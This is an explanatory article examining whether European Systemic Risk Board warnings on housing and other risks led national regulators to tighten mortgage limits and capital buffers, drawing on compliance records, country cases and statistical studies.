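# Do Public Macroprudential Warnings Change Policy or Market Behaviour?

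## What a macroprudential warning is and whom it is meant to move

A macroprudential warning is an official statement that a danger in the financial system has grown large enough to threaten the wider economy. In the European Union, these warnings come from the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which started work in January 2011, after the global financial crisis. Its members monitor banks, insurers, investment funds and markets across the EU. They can warn governments, regulators and the public, but they cannot compel anyone to act.

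It is hard to establish whether a warning leads anyone to act. The ESRB tends to warn a country when its housing market already looks vulnerable, which is also when the country's own regulators have most reason to tighten the rules. The warning may therefore not be the cause of a tightening that follows it, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the warning.

### A housing boom and the tools against it

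Systemic risk is the risk that trouble spreads through the financial system and harms the wider economy. Housing is the standard example. Suppose interest rates are low and home prices are climbing fast, partly because all the banks are lending. Every bank's mortgage book looks safe because a borrower who can't pay can sell at a profit. A household buys a €400,000 flat with a €380,000 loan, and then prices fall by 15%. The flat is now worth €340,000, €40,000 less than the debt. If several hundred thousand households are in the same position, they cut their spending, some default, and the banks that lose money lend less to firms that had nothing to do with housing.

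A supervisor who checks banks one at a time can miss this, since each loan looked reasonable when the bank made it. Macroprudential policy consists of rules that aim to protect the financial system as a whole rather than single firms. Two kinds of rule matter most here. The first is the capital buffer, which is extra loss-absorbing capital that banks must hold. Regulators raise one version, the countercyclical capital buffer, in good times and release it in bad ones, so that banks can absorb losses and keep lending. For a bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets (its loans and investments, adjusted for how risky they are), a 1% buffer means €1 billion of capital.

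A borrower-based measure limits the loan itself, relative to the home's value or the borrower's income. A cap of 80% of the home's value would have held the loan in the example to €320,000, less than the flat was worth even after the fall. France limits repayments to 35% of a borrower's income and loan terms to 25 years, according to *European Systemic Risk Board*, a Banque de France overview (Joyez, Massengo and colleagues, 2025). A household with an income of €5,000 a month can therefore spend up to €1,750 a month on repayments, which supports a loan of about €413,000 over 25 years at 2% interest. Over 30 years the same payment would support about €473,000, so a regulator might want to cap the term as well.

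### Why regulators wait

These tools are unpleasant to use. A lending limit shuts some buyers out of the market this year, and they know who is responsible, but nobody sees the crisis it may have averted. Policymakers call the resulting tendency to delay "inaction bias". In the usual account, which the legal scholar Schammo (2019) sets out and then criticises in detail in *Inaction in Macroprudential Supervision*, the costs of tightening are immediate and visible while the benefits are distant and uncertain. Political pressure and lobbying make the imbalance worse.

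Schammo did not treat every delay as a failure, though. A regulator who waits may learn more about where the economy is heading, and tightening can impose losses that are hard to reverse. But the losses from a financial crisis are also hard to reverse, so the same reasoning can favour acting first. Economists have no agreed measure of financial stability, so no formula can settle the matter and regulators need discretion, including the freedom to do nothing. This can make it hard for outsiders to tell timidity from sound judgement. Schammo did not try to prove that national authorities suffer from the bias, noting that inaction is harder to observe than action.

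Delay in one country can hurt its neighbours, which is a reason to have a European body that pushes for action. *Can Soft Law Bodies be Effective?* (Ferran and Alexander, 2011) gives a largely legal and political explanation of why that body has no power to compel action. EU law, as the European Commission reads it, does not let legislators hand an agency decisions that involve political discretion or complex economic assessments, and judging systemic risk involves both. National governments also wanted to keep frontline supervision for themselves. In Ferran and Alexander's view, a body that could only warn and recommend stayed just within these limits.

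The ESRB now presents this as a strength. *Building on a decade of success* (2024), written by four senior ESRB figures, argues that non-binding instruments let the ESRB address a wide range of risks without waiting for legislation. It also credits majority voting, which stops any one member from blocking a warning. The board has 78 member institutions and 37 votes, most of them held by governors of national central banks. The voting rule matters because a governor may well take part in a decision to warn the governor's own country.

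National authorities have binding macroprudential powers. Since the mid-2010s, the European Central Bank (ECB) has also been able to add to national macroprudential requirements for banks in the countries whose banking supervision it shares. When a regulator in one of those countries raises a capital buffer after a warning, the ECB's power to raise it anyway may have influenced the decision.

### Warnings, recommendations and the record so far

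The ESRB issues a warning when it finds a significant systemic risk. The warning prescribes no specific remedy, and the addressee has no legal duty to reply. A recommendation sets out what the addressee should do, often with a deadline, and the addressee must follow it or explain why not, a rule known as "act or explain". If the ESRB finds the explanation inadequate, it can take the matter to the EU's Council of ministers and the European Parliament. A recommendation needs two-thirds of the votes, while a warning needs only a simple majority. In practice the two overlap a little. The ESRB's *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) states that supervisors "should adopt measures" to protect important payment systems, but leaves the choice of measures to them. When a warning gets a weak response, the ESRB can follow it with a recommendation.

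The ESRB's *Warnings* page lists five rounds of public warnings.

| Adopted | Published | Addressees | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 September 2016 | 28 November 2016 | Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Sweden, the United Kingdom | Medium-term vulnerabilities in housing |
| 27 June 2019 | 23 September 2019 | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Iceland, Norway | Medium-term vulnerabilities in housing |
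| 2 December 2021 | 11 February 2022 | Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary, Liechtenstein, Slovakia | Medium-term vulnerabilities in housing |
| 22 September 2022 | 29 September 2022 | The EU and its national supervisors | General vulnerabilities after Russia's invasion of Ukraine |
| 25 June 2026 | 7 July 2026 | All EU institutions and member states | Cyber risks from frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems |

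The 2026 warning appears to be the latest as of early December 2026. The ESRB also covers Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein, which are outside the EU but belong to the European Economic Area.

The list may also be incomplete because the ESRB decides case by case whether to publish, and publishing takes a two-thirds vote. Any warning it chose to keep private is missing from the record. In the three housing rounds, the ESRB gave each country time to respond, and 67 to 88 days passed before it published. Regulators therefore received the news before investors, so anyone testing for a reaction has to use the date when the group being studied received it.

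Formally, a warning is a message from one set of officials to another. The addressees include no banks, funds or households. The ESRB may not address financial firms directly, and it did not address its 2026 warning to AI companies either. If a warning influences anyone else, it is because they learn of a message addressed to officials.

### How a warning could work

The simplest possibility is that a warning tells its addressee something new. The ESRB monitors risks across borders and sectors, and its reviewers said it tries to detect vulnerabilities that national authorities might miss. If warnings work by informing, regulators who had been more optimistic than the ESRB should respond most, and a private warning should work as well as a public one. This is probably not the main way housing warnings influence regulators, because national central banks sit on the ESRB, supply it with data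 and know their own mortgage markets well. Savers and foreign investors have more to learn from a warning.

Embarrassment, by contrast, needs an audience. Naming and shaming means publicly identifying a poor performer so that its reputation or financing suffers until it changes. A regulator convinced by the ESRB's analysis could start work as soon as it arrived and announce measures whenever they were ready, but one who fears bad publicity has a reason to announce something before publication. A cluster of announcements in those 67 to 88 days, or soon after, would therefore suggest that concern for reputation prompted them. It would also be a reason to check whether the new measures restrain any lending, since a regulator under public pressure mainly needs to be seen to act.

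A warning gives political cover to regulators who already want to tighten policy but are blocked by a finance minister. The ESRB's reviewers thought that authorities facing political obstacles may welcome a recommendation. They wrote that the 2022 warning had helped policymakers push through reforms, but conceded that its effect was difficult to quantify. If warnings work this way, we would expect to find draft measures that predate the warning, officials who cite it when defending them, and little movement where the regulator already disagreed with the ESRB. The earlier drafts make it hard to establish cause, because they suggest that the country would have acted anyway, when the warning may have been what got them adopted.

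The threat of a warning might also be enough to change policy. The same reviewers argued that national authorities act early because they know the ESRB will otherwise single them out. In that case, tightening should come before warnings, including in countries that never receive one, and the warned countries are the ones where the threat failed. A comparison of warned and unwarned countries would then understate the ESRB's influence, perhaps badly. The argument is convenient for the ESRB, since any year without warnings can count as a success. It also assumes that regulators can foresee a warning. The reviewers described a framework clear enough for everyone to do so as a goal, which suggests that regulators could not yet count on one.

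Finally, a warning might lead investors to reprice bank shares or bonds. If it contains news for them, prices should move on the day of publication, and more expensive funding could lead banks to lend less even if regulators did nothing. Bank shares might fall because investors now expect losses on mortgages, or because they expect regulators to demand more capital. Bank bonds would probably fall in the first case but could rise in the second, since extra capital protects bondholders. Flat prices would be evidence against this route only, because a warning that investors expected could still embarrass a minister into acting.

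### What two lawyers expected in 2010

Ferran and Alexander finished their working paper in November 2010, two months before the ESRB opened, with funding from the ECB, which provides the ESRB's secretariat. A British parliamentary committee had already raised the prospect of a "toothless talking shop", which Ferran and Alexander thought too gloomy. They looked at international finance, where most standards are soft law, meaning rules that nobody can enforce in court but that countries often follow. Countries do so partly because compliance can lower their borrowing costs, and partly because other bodies check on them and publish the results.

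Two conditions stood out in their account. The first was a reputation for competence, which the ESRB would have to earn by warning of the risks that materialised and not of those that didn't. That standard is hard to apply. Some of the dangers in the 2022 warning never arrived, and an outsider can't easily tell a false alarm from a danger that was averted because people heeded the warning.

The second condition was legal support from other bodies, and they thought the ESRB was better placed in this respect than its international counterparts. National authorities must supply it with information. The European supervisory authorities, which coordinate the supervision of banks, insurers and markets, must take the "utmost account" of its warnings and recommendations. Many of these legal provisions, including the duty to act or explain, apply only to recommendations, so a warning on its own depends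 more on reputation.

Ferran and Alexander also saw limits. Before the financial crisis, warnings from soft-law bodies had gone unheeded, and powerful countries that needed no financial help had been especially hard to influence. Their more original worry was that the ESRB might become too cautious. Because a public warning could unsettle markets and trigger legal consequences, the board might become habitually reluctant to issue one. The ESRB published its first warning almost six years after it opened and has published only five rounds. This is what they feared, although the low count could also mean that few risks met the bar, or that regulators acted before the ESRB had to.

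## The official record of what warned countries did

The ESRB's reviewers reported in December 2024 that all 18 countries that received a housing warning tightened their rules afterwards. Most raised capital buffers or introduced borrower-based measures. The ESRB later judged the response adequate in eight countries and inadequate in ten, and sent recommendations to eight of those ten.

All 18 countries tightened, but this is limited evidence that the warnings had an effect, because European regulators adjust these rules often. Every country in the European Economic Area notified the ESRB of at least one macroprudential action in the year to March 2025, and again in the following year. Some of those actions loosened the rules or matched another country's measure. Still, by March 2026, 25 of the area's 30 countries had a positive countercyclical buffer in force or had announced one, according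 to the ESRB's latest annual report. Regulators probably used these tools less in 2016, but a country that tightened in the years after a warning was doing what many of its neighbours also did.

The verdicts on adequacy are more informative. The reviewers did not name the eight countries that passed, but the list of 18 minus Bulgaria, Croatia and the countries that received recommendations leaves the following.

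| Year of warning | Adequate response | Inadequate response |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | United Kingdom | Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Sweden |
| 2019 | Czech Republic, France, Iceland, Norway | Germany |
| 2021 | Hungary, Liechtenstein, Slovakia | Bulgaria, Croatia |

Only one of the eight countries in the 2016 round passed, compared with seven of the ten in the later rounds. The 2016 group had more chances to fail, because the ESRB reassessed housing markets in 2019 and 2021, and a poor result in either assessment led to a recommendation. Austria, for example, avoided a recommendation in 2019 but received one in 2021. Regulators may also have learned to take warnings more seriously.

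The ESRB also judges a country's policy against its current level of risk, so a country rated "inadequate" may have acted on its warning but tightened too little to keep up with the housing boom. The ESRB (2022) reported that vulnerabilities had persisted in Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden despite recent measures.

### What became of Bulgaria and Croatia

When the reviewers wrote, the ESRB planned to reassess Bulgaria and Croatia in the first quarter of 2025. Both countries adopted mortgage limits around that time. Bulgaria capped new loans at 85% of the home's value and repayments at 50% of the borrower's income from 1 October 2024, 34 months after the ESRB adopted its warning. Croatia's caps of 90% and 45% applied from 1 July 2025, 43 months after its warning.

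The ESRB does not appear to have published a verdict that names Bulgaria or Croatia. *General Board of European Systemic Risk Board held 57th regular meeting* (2025), its announcement after the quarter's last board meeting, mentioned neither. The ESRB's annual report for 2024 said that, in a reassessment, it found that some countries with fast-moving housing markets had recently adopted policies it expected to be sufficient. The report didn't name the countries, though Bulgaria and Croatia fit the description. In July 2025 a senior ESRB official told the European Parliament that the board had issued eight housing recommendations, the same number as in December, so neither country had received one by then.

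The Croatian case shows how hard it is to tell whether a warning prompted a measure. In its *Notification template for borrower-based measures* (2025), the Croatian National Bank justified its limits by pointing to rapid growth in household lending and loose lending standards, and did not mention the ESRB's warning. That omission is only weak evidence that the warning played no part, because the form required the bank to describe the risk, not to say who first raised it.

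Croatia had probably begun work on its mortgage limits before the ESRB's reviewers named it as due for reassessment. It announced the limits on 22 January 2025, only weeks after the review came out, but the central bank had tested them on loans granted between August 2023 and July 2024. Most EU member states also had mortgage limits by then. Bulgaria was the 23rd of the 27 to adopt them and Croatia the 24th, according to the Croatian National Bank's *Macroprudential Diagnostics No. 25* (2025).

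The central bank also did not expect the limits to restrain mortgages much. It estimated that they would have reduced the number of new housing loans by 3% and of other consumer loans by 14%. The ESRB's warning was about housing, but Croatia's main response to lending risks mostly affected other consumer loans.

Croatian housing loans then grew by 12.7% in the year to June 2026, up from an average of about 10% a year before the limits. The central bank said that new loans had become sounder on average, but it decided to cut the share of property-backed loans that may exceed the 90% cap from 20% to 10%, as reported in IntelliNews' *Croatia's central bank to tighten consumer lending limits from October*. Credit and house prices were still growing faster than incomes in July 2026, according to the Croatian National Bank's *CNB Council* (2026). If the ESRB counted Croatia's limits as sufficient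 in early 2025, that judgement now looks optimistic.

### How the ESRB grades its own members

The ESRB formally grades responses to its recommendations, but not to its warnings. Across 24 recommendations on all subjects, its reviewers found that addressees had complied in 61% of cases, largely complied in 16% and partially complied in 3%. In the other 20%, addressees had not acted but had given an explanation that the ESRB accepted. The reviewers knew of only one case of outright non-compliance, which concerned the risk that investors run short of cash when they must post extra collateral.

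These percentages are not specific to housing. The reviewers counted each grade for each addressee once, so a recommendation with 90 addressees has 90 times the weight of a recommendation to a single country. Compliance with housing recommendations looked worse, at least initially. Of the six countries that received them in 2019, the ESRB graded one as fully compliant by February 2022 (Luxembourg), three as largely compliant (Belgium, Denmark and Sweden) and two as only partially compliant (Finland and the Netherlands). These grades were interim, and the ESRB's *Compliance report* (2023) gave the final ones.

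Luxembourg received the top grade in the same announcement that listed it among the countries with persistent housing vulnerabilities. This was possible because the grade measures whether a country did what the ESRB asked, not whether the risk fell.

The scoring is also generous to countries that justify doing nothing. According to the ESRB's *Compliance report of Country-specific Recommendations of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2024), assessors give each item a score between 0 and 1. Three-quarters of the score depends on the content of the measure, an eighth on whether it was proportionate and an eighth on proper reporting. For content, an accepted explanation for inaction earns a full 1, the same as carrying out the recommendation.

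Germany and Austria were both rated "fully compliant" under this system, although they had left three of the six recommended items undone. Under the published weights, Germany scores about 0.95, above the 0.90 needed for the top grade. If accepted explanations had received no credit for content, Germany would have scored about 0.58 and Austria about 0.63, and both would have been rated "partially compliant".

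Accepting a good explanation may be reasonable, since "act or explain" is meant to leave room for one and a pointless limit helps nobody. But the people who judge the explanations work for institutions that have to offer them too, which gives them some reason to be lenient. The team that assessed Germany and Austria came from authorities in Portugal, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, and the last two countries had received housing recommendations themselves. No assessor graded their own authority, but the ESRB's General Board approves every report, and governors of national central banks hold most of its votes.

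A 20% rate of accepted inaction could mean that the ESRB often asks for action that turns out to be unnecessary, or that its members are lenient with one another. The grades can't show which explanation is right, or what addressees would have done if the ESRB had never written to them.

### Germany from the warning to the buffers

Germany is a useful case because it received a warning, then a recommendation, and then a grade.

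| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June 2019 | The ESRB adopts a warning on German housing |
| 23 September 2019 | The ESRB publishes the warning |
| September 2021 | The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, launches a regular collection of data on new housing loans |
| 2 December 2021 | The ESRB adopts a recommendation that asks for a cap on loans relative to the home's value, capital measures, closer monitoring and, if needed, limits relative to income |
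| January 2022 | German authorities publicly urge banks to lend cautiously and do not impose a cap |
| 11 February 2022 | The ESRB publishes the recommendation and notes that Germany has announced new measures since receiving it |
| 1 February 2023 | A countercyclical buffer of 0.75% takes effect, and Germany also introduces a 2% buffer for housing loans |
| July 2024 | The ESRB grades Germany "fully compliant" |
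| May 2025 | Germany halves the housing buffer to 1% |

Germany announced its measures within 71 days of the recommendation's adoption and before the public knew about the recommendation, which fits a wish to avoid embarrassment. The warning had gone 29 months without a response that the ESRB considered adequate. This suggests that the recommendation had more influence than the warning, although much else had changed by late 2021. The pandemic had begun, house prices had kept rising, and the Bundesbank thought that homes were overvalued by 20% to 35%.

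The choice of measures matters as much as the timing. Germany's buffers helped preserve about €23.9 billion of capital that its banks held above their requirements. This made the banks safer, but BaFin, the German financial supervisor, found that the housing buffer had not reduced the supply of mortgages. A cap would have excluded some buyers, but Germany declined to impose one or to set limits relative to income.

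The German authorities defended these decisions with data from a credit broker, which showed that the average new loan had fallen from 83% of the home's value in 2019 to 73% in the second half of 2022. A cap therefore seemed unnecessary to them. The ESRB's assessors accepted the argument but noted that one broker's customers might not represent the market and that official appeals were unlikely to have as much effect as a cap.

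Much of the improvement came from rising interest rates, which led lenders to ask for bigger deposits and borrowers to provide them. Germany therefore earned its grade partly because market conditions had changed. Repayments were taking up a larger share of borrowers' incomes, but the assessors thought the data were too inconsistent to set a limit on that basis. In 2023 the ESRB had separately judged that Germany only partially met its policy criteria, which is hard to reconcile with the "fully compliant" grade a year later.

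### Political cover or foot-dragging

The ESRB's reviewers thought that a recommendation could give regulators political cover, but they named no country where this had happened. Economists took a harsher view of national authorities in FM magazine's early 2022 article *ECB confronts housing bubble with limited tools*. Grégory Claeys of Bruegel, a think tank, said that politicians face no consequences for failing to act, and called for an independent council that could "bite". According to the article, national regulators often include government officials, who would lose votes if they made mortgages harder to get.

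In Germany, the foot-dragging view explains more. The finance minister publicly resisted a cap on loans relative to the home's value. Political cover should help regulators overcome this kind of resistance, but in the ESRB's 2024 assessment Germany still had no such cap, despite the recommendation. The capital buffers may be different. They imposed no visible cost on home buyers, and supervisors could plausibly have used the recommendation to get them through. To establish this, we would need evidence that BaFin had wanted the buffers earlier and that somebody had stood in its way.

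Austria fits the political-cover view somewhat better. It made its lending limits legally binding on 1 August 2022, eight months after the ESRB's recommendation, and the ESRB's assessors reported that the share of risky new loans then fell. But this came almost six years after the ESRB's first warning. Any political cover the recommendation gave Austrian regulators lasted about three years, as Austria made the limits non-binding again from July 2025, though it kept the same percentages.

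The two views are compatible, since politicians can block action for years and a country can then move quickly when an outside body gives its regulators an argument. They differ, though, on what a warning needs in order to work. A public statement may be enough when the regulator is willing to act and the obstacle is a reluctant minister, but a binding power is probably necessary when the regulator is reluctant too.

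### Why tightening after a warning may not be an effect of it

The ESRB warns a country about housing only when it finds both a significant risk and an insufficient policy response. All 18 warned countries therefore had policies that the ESRB considered inadequate at the time. Some would have improved them without a warning, so crediting the warnings with every improvement exaggerates their effect.

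Comparing the 18 with countries that received no warning would mislead in the other direction. In its 2022 assessment, the ESRB described the remaining countries as those where it had found no build-up of material vulnerabilities or where existing policy was already sufficient. The warned countries would therefore look worse on a simple comparison of policy adequacy, and readers might wrongly conclude that warnings do harm.

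Countries may also act early to avoid a warning. Fourteen of the 27 EU member states have received a housing warning. Croatia's adoption of borrower-based measures brought the number of member states with them to 24, so at least ten of the 13 unwarned countries must have had them. Fear of a warning may have prompted some of these measures, an effect that the record of the 18 would miss. But if the regulators acted for their own reasons, many of the warned countries would probably have acted without a warning too, and the record overstates the ESRB's influence. The number of countries with measures is compatible with either explanation.

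A further difficulty is that national authorities help to write the warnings. The ESRB's board usually decides by consensus, and the ESRB consults the national authorities concerned in its regular reviews of countries' macroprudential policies. A central bank that is already preparing a new buffer has little reason to resist a warning about its own country, because it will soon have a measure to announce, and it may even welcome the support. A central bank with no such plans has more reason to argue for delay or softer wording. Warnings would then tend to go to countries that were already about to tighten, and tightening would tend to follow even if the warnings had no effect. According to the reviewers, the ESRB's secretariat offers an impartial view to offset national bias. This should reduce the problem but is unlikely to remove it.

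### How much the warnings could have added

Eight of the 18 countries (44%) responded adequately. To estimate the effect of the warnings, we need to subtract the share that would have done so without a warning. If that share is 25%, or four to five countries, the warnings added 19 percentage points. If it is 40%, or about seven countries, they added 4 points, the equivalent of less than one country.

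If we count Bulgaria's and Croatia's responses as adequate because of their new mortgage limits, the total rises to ten out of 18, or 56%.

| Share that would have acted adequately anyway | Effect if 8 of 18 passed | Effect if 10 of 18 passed |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 19 points | 31 points |
| 40% | 4 points | 16 points |
| 50% | −6 points | 6 points |

A negative effect would mean that warnings discouraged countries from acting adequately. This is possible but seems unlikely, so 50% is probably too high if only eight countries passed. There are so few countries that changing one grade moves the result by almost 6 points, which is more than the effect in the 40% case.

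No official source estimates the share of countries that would have acted anyway, and the regression studies of regulators' decisions can only approximate it. The results of the three rounds do limit how large the warnings' effect could have been. Only one of the eight countries in the 2016 round passed (13%), so the warnings can't have raised that group's pass rate by more than 13 percentage points, even if every country would otherwise have failed. Seven of ten passed in the later rounds, so the effect there could have been as large as 70 points. If warnings led many countries to adopt adequate policies, they must have done so mainly after 2016.

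## Statistical studies of national regulators' decisions

No published study appears to isolate the effect of ESRB warnings on regulators' decisions. The closest examines a 2011 ESRB recommendation. Other researchers have studied which countries tighten their rules and when, but none included a variable for warnings. Their results still suggest how much of regulators' behaviour other factors can explain.

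### The ESRB's first recommendation

Ehrmann and Schure (2020), in *The European Systemic Risk Board*, reviewed the board's early years and assessed the effect of its first public recommendation. They compared it with the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents and, like the European board, has no direct regulatory power. They thought this lack of power might help both bodies stay independent and objective in the long run.

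The recommendation concerned loans in foreign currencies. If a household earns Hungarian forints but owes Swiss francs, its debt in forints grows whenever the forint falls against the franc. According to Westman (2011), in *European Systemic Risk Board's first recommendation deals with foreign currency loans*, the aim was to stop these risks from growing until they threatened financial stability, so the recommendation could succeed without producing a visible change.

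Even a clear fall in this lending after 2011 would be weak evidence that the recommendation worked. Austria's financial regulator, the FMA, said when the recommendation came out that outstanding foreign-currency loans had already shrunk by more than 16% since autumn 2008, and that its own measures had almost stopped new ones to households. Latvia and Lithuania had the most foreign-currency lending, but it was mainly in euros, so it became domestic-currency lending when they joined the euro in 2014 and 2015, whatever their regulators did.

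The recommendation was also a stronger instrument than a warning. It gave addressees less freedom than usual to explain inaction, as the ESRB (2015) noted in its follow-up report. Any effect it had was probably larger than a warning's would be.

### Official formulas for the buffer

If outside advice shapes policy, the effect might be clearest in the countercyclical buffer, because regulators have a formula for setting it. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes global standards for banks, published a guide based on the credit gap, the difference between a country's ratio of private credit to GDP and that ratio's long-run trend. Below a gap of 2 percentage points, the buffer is zero. Between 2 and 10 points, it equals 0.3125 times the gap, minus 0.625, so a gap of 6 points gives a buffer of 1.25%. Above 10 points, it stays at 2.5%.

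Döme and Sigmund (2025), in *From Official Guidelines to Practice*, tested whether regulators in 29 countries (EU members plus Norway and Iceland) used this guide from 2015 to 2023. If regulators had followed it exactly, each extra point of buffer under the formula would have come with an extra point in the actual buffer. The estimate was −0.03, with a standard error of 0.08, so there was no sign that they followed the guide.

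The test provides limited evidence, though, because credit was below its trend in most countries for most of the period, and the formula gave a buffer of zero at least three-quarters of the time. Regulators chose an average buffer of 0.30%, compared with 0.16% under the formula, so their departures from it did not make buffers lower on average.

In 2014 the ESRB recommended that regulators also consider other indicators, such as loan growth, house prices and the current account. Döme and Sigmund concluded that regulators don't rely on these either, but their results are mixed. In their basic model, which compared each country with itself over time, none of the indicators was statistically significant. When they also compared countries with one another, household loan growth was significant in all three models. An extra 10 percentage points of growth over two years went with a buffer 0.25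 to 0.40 percentage points higher.

Those three models cover only 19 or 20 countries, and other lasting differences between countries could account for the pattern. Regulators would probably watch household credit even without the ESRB's advice, so a strong association between loan growth and buffers wouldn't show that they had followed it.

### Who makes the decision

National institutions seem to matter more. Edge and Liang (2020), in *Financial Stability Governance and Basel III Macroprudential Capital Buffers*, studied 54 countries from 2015 to 2019. Most had a financial stability committee, which typically brings together the central bank, the bank regulator and the finance ministry. Thirteen of these committees were relatively strong, with a legal basis, a chair, a voting procedure and some power to act. Eleven of the 13 could only require another authority to comply or explain.

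Under average economic conditions, a country with a strong committee had a 21% chance of using the countercyclical buffer in a given year, compared with 7% for a country with one of the weakest committees. Strong committees were also associated with a larger response to lending booms. If credit growth was one standard deviation above average for two years, the probabilities rose to 50% and 18%.

A severe financial crisis might lead a country both to create a strong committee and to use the buffer, so Edge and Liang controlled for the cost of each country's crisis. The difference in buffer use remained, but it was only borderline significant when they left out the United Kingdom and France, where the committee sets the buffer itself. The evidence that a "comply or explain" power helps is therefore suggestive but not strong. Edge and Liang found no statistically significant effect when a committee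 only gave formal advice on the buffer, which is the closer parallel to a warning. Only eight countries had this arrangement, so the study could easily have missed a real effect.

How supervisors are funded may also matter. Döme and Sigmund found that buffers were about 0.4 to 0.6 points higher in countries where banks don't help fund their supervisors. They raised the possibility that banks influence the supervisors they fund.

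The best evidence on mortgage limits comes from *Implementing Borrower-Based Measures in the EU*, a presentation by four ECB economists (Durante, Milone and colleagues, 2025). It compares the 27 member states from 2014 to 2024. In 17 of them, the central bank alone decides on these limits. After adjustment for the economy and the housing market, these countries were 13 percentage points more likely than the other ten to have limits based on borrowers' incomes. They were no more likely to cap loans relative to the home's value, but their caps were 11 percentage points tighter for first-time buyers and 13 points tighter for other buyers. On a €400,000 flat, a cap that is 11 points tighter lowers the maximum loan by €44,000.

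Authorities other than central banks mostly acted once households were already deep in debt. They were 52 percentage points more likely to have a loan-to-value cap when household debt was high, while central banks were about equally likely to have one either way. This is what inaction bias would predict. However, the sample is effectively smaller than its roughly 1,000 quarterly observations, because a cap that stays in force for five years supplies 20 of them, and the presentation mentions no adjustment for this.

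Edge and Liang found nearly the opposite for the countercyclical buffer. The probability that a country used it was 45% to 50% if a committee or the finance ministry set it, but only 13% to 18% if the central bank or bank regulator did. Only six countries gave the decision to a committee or ministry, so a few cases could explain the result. It may also reflect the difference between the tools, since politicians have less reason to resist a buffer than a mortgage cap, as in Germany.

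The ESRB's record is consistent with the findings on mortgage limits. The table combines Durante and colleagues' classification of member states with the ESRB's assessments of the countries it warned.

| Who decides on mortgage limits | Member states | Received a housing warning | Responded adequately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central bank alone | 17 | 5 | 3 |
| Another authority | 10 | 9 | 1 |

In the second row, only Poland never received a warning and only France responded adequately. With so few countries, a gap in responses this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Several countries in the second row also have high household debt, which may make an adequate response harder. Still, warnings don't appear to have made up for the lack of an independent decision-maker.

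This doesn't settle whether institutions matter more than outside advice, because the advice may have shaped the institutions. In 2011 the ESRB recommended that central banks play a leading role in macroprudential policy, and many countries passed the relevant laws over the next three years. If the recommendation influenced those laws, some of the apparent effect of institutions is due to the ESRB.

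Durante and colleagues also included each country only from the date its law allowed mortgage limits. Luxembourg received its warning in 2016 but had no such law until December 2019, so their method could not detect whether the warning hastened the law.

### A buffer for normal times

The strongest predictor of buffers in Döme and Sigmund's data was a "positive neutral" buffer policy, which spread from one regulator to another. The policy requires banks to hold some extra capital even when credit growth is normal, so that regulators can release it when a shock arrives. Countries with this policy had buffers 0.9 to 1.0 points higher than the others. This result is close to a tautology, since the policy consists of setting a higher buffer, and the reasons regulators adopted it are more interesting.

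ESRB warnings are an unlikely reason. Döme and Sigmund classified the Czech Republic, Iceland, Norway and Sweden as having the policy from the start of 2015, before the first warning. Lithuania followed in 2017, Denmark and Ireland in 2018, Estonia in 2022 and the Netherlands in 2023. Six of these nine countries (67%) received a housing warning at some point, compared with 16 of the 29 countries in the full sample (55%).

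Shared experience is a more likely explanation. Many regulators had little buffer to release when the pandemic began, because their indicators had shown no excessive credit growth in the preceding years. Those who had built up a buffer could cut it to support lending, and others could see the advantage. The Basel Committee and the ECB have since acknowledged the benefits of building buffers early. If ideas spread like this, the ESRB may have more influence by giving central bankers a place to share experience than by issuing public warnings.

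But the pandemic hit every country at once, and regulators could have learned the same lesson separately. Döme and Sigmund suggested analysing the text of buffer announcements. A regulator that borrowed the idea from another country would be more likely to cite that country's framework, and the same analysis could find references to ESRB warnings.

### How to test the warnings

The standard method for a question like this is difference-in-differences. Researchers measure how policy changed in the countries that received a warning, then subtract the change over the same period in countries that didn't. If the average loan-to-value cap falls from 90% to 82% in the warned countries and from 88% to 83% in the others, the estimated effect is a tightening of 3 percentage points (8 minus 5).

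The subtraction removes lasting differences between the two groups, along with any shock that affects both equally, such as a rise in interest rates. The method works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the warnings, an assumption called "parallel trends". Researchers can check whether the groups moved together before the warnings, but not whether they would have continued to without them.

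The Netherlands shows how the assumption can fail. It lowered its loan-to-value cap by one percentage point a year, from 106% in 2012 to 100% in 2018, according to the list of rule changes in *Illusive Compliance and Elusive Risk-shifting after Macroprudential Tightening* (Koetter, Noth and Wöbbeking, 2025). The annual cuts started in 2013, before the ESRB's warning of September 2016, but those of January 2017 and January 2018 would look like a response to it.

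The ESRB assessed housing markets in three rounds (ESRB, 2024), which would help researchers a little. They could compare the eight countries warned in 2016 with the ten warned later, until those ten received their warnings. They should date each measure from its announcement, since a buffer can take a year to come into force.

It would be harder to account for how the ESRB chose which countries to warn, for the reasons in the previous section. The most convincing comparison would be with countries that the ESRB almost warned, because their risks and policies would have been similar to those of the warned countries. There may be only a handful of these near misses.

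Even the full sample has only 18 warned countries and 13 that have never received a public warning about housing. The simplest test compares the share of each group that acted adequately. If about half of all countries do so, the standard error of the difference between the groups is √(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/18 + 1/13)), or about 18 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of being detected at the usual 5% significance level, an effect must be about 2.8 times the standard error, or roughly 50 percentage points. For example, warnings would have to raise the share that acts adequately from 25% to 75%.

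The effects that seemed plausible from the official record were much smaller. If warnings raised the share from 25% to 44%, this test would miss the effect about four times in five. Researchers would need nearly 100 countries in each group to detect a 20-point effect reliably, more than Europe has. They could do better with a finer measure, such as the share of new loans above 90% of the home's value, and with several observations before and after each warning. But a study that found no effect would be weak evidence that warnings don't work.

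### Whether tightening lowers the risk

A warning that leads to tighter rules helps only if the rules reduce the danger. In *House price booms and policy choices*, a review for the ECB, Fell (2026) pooled 2,067 estimates from 81 studies. After correcting for researchers' bias towards publishing striking results, Fell found that the average tightening lowered housing credit growth by 0.037 standard deviations over four quarters, and house price growth by 0.022.

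These effects are small. Mortgage growth in Durante and colleagues' data has a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, and on that scale a typical tightening would reduce credit growth by about 0.2 points. Even this may be too high, because a simpler regression put the effect on credit at almost exactly zero. Fell set that regression aside as biased towards zero, but many meta-analysts treat it as a correction in its own right and would conclude that the average effect may be negligible.

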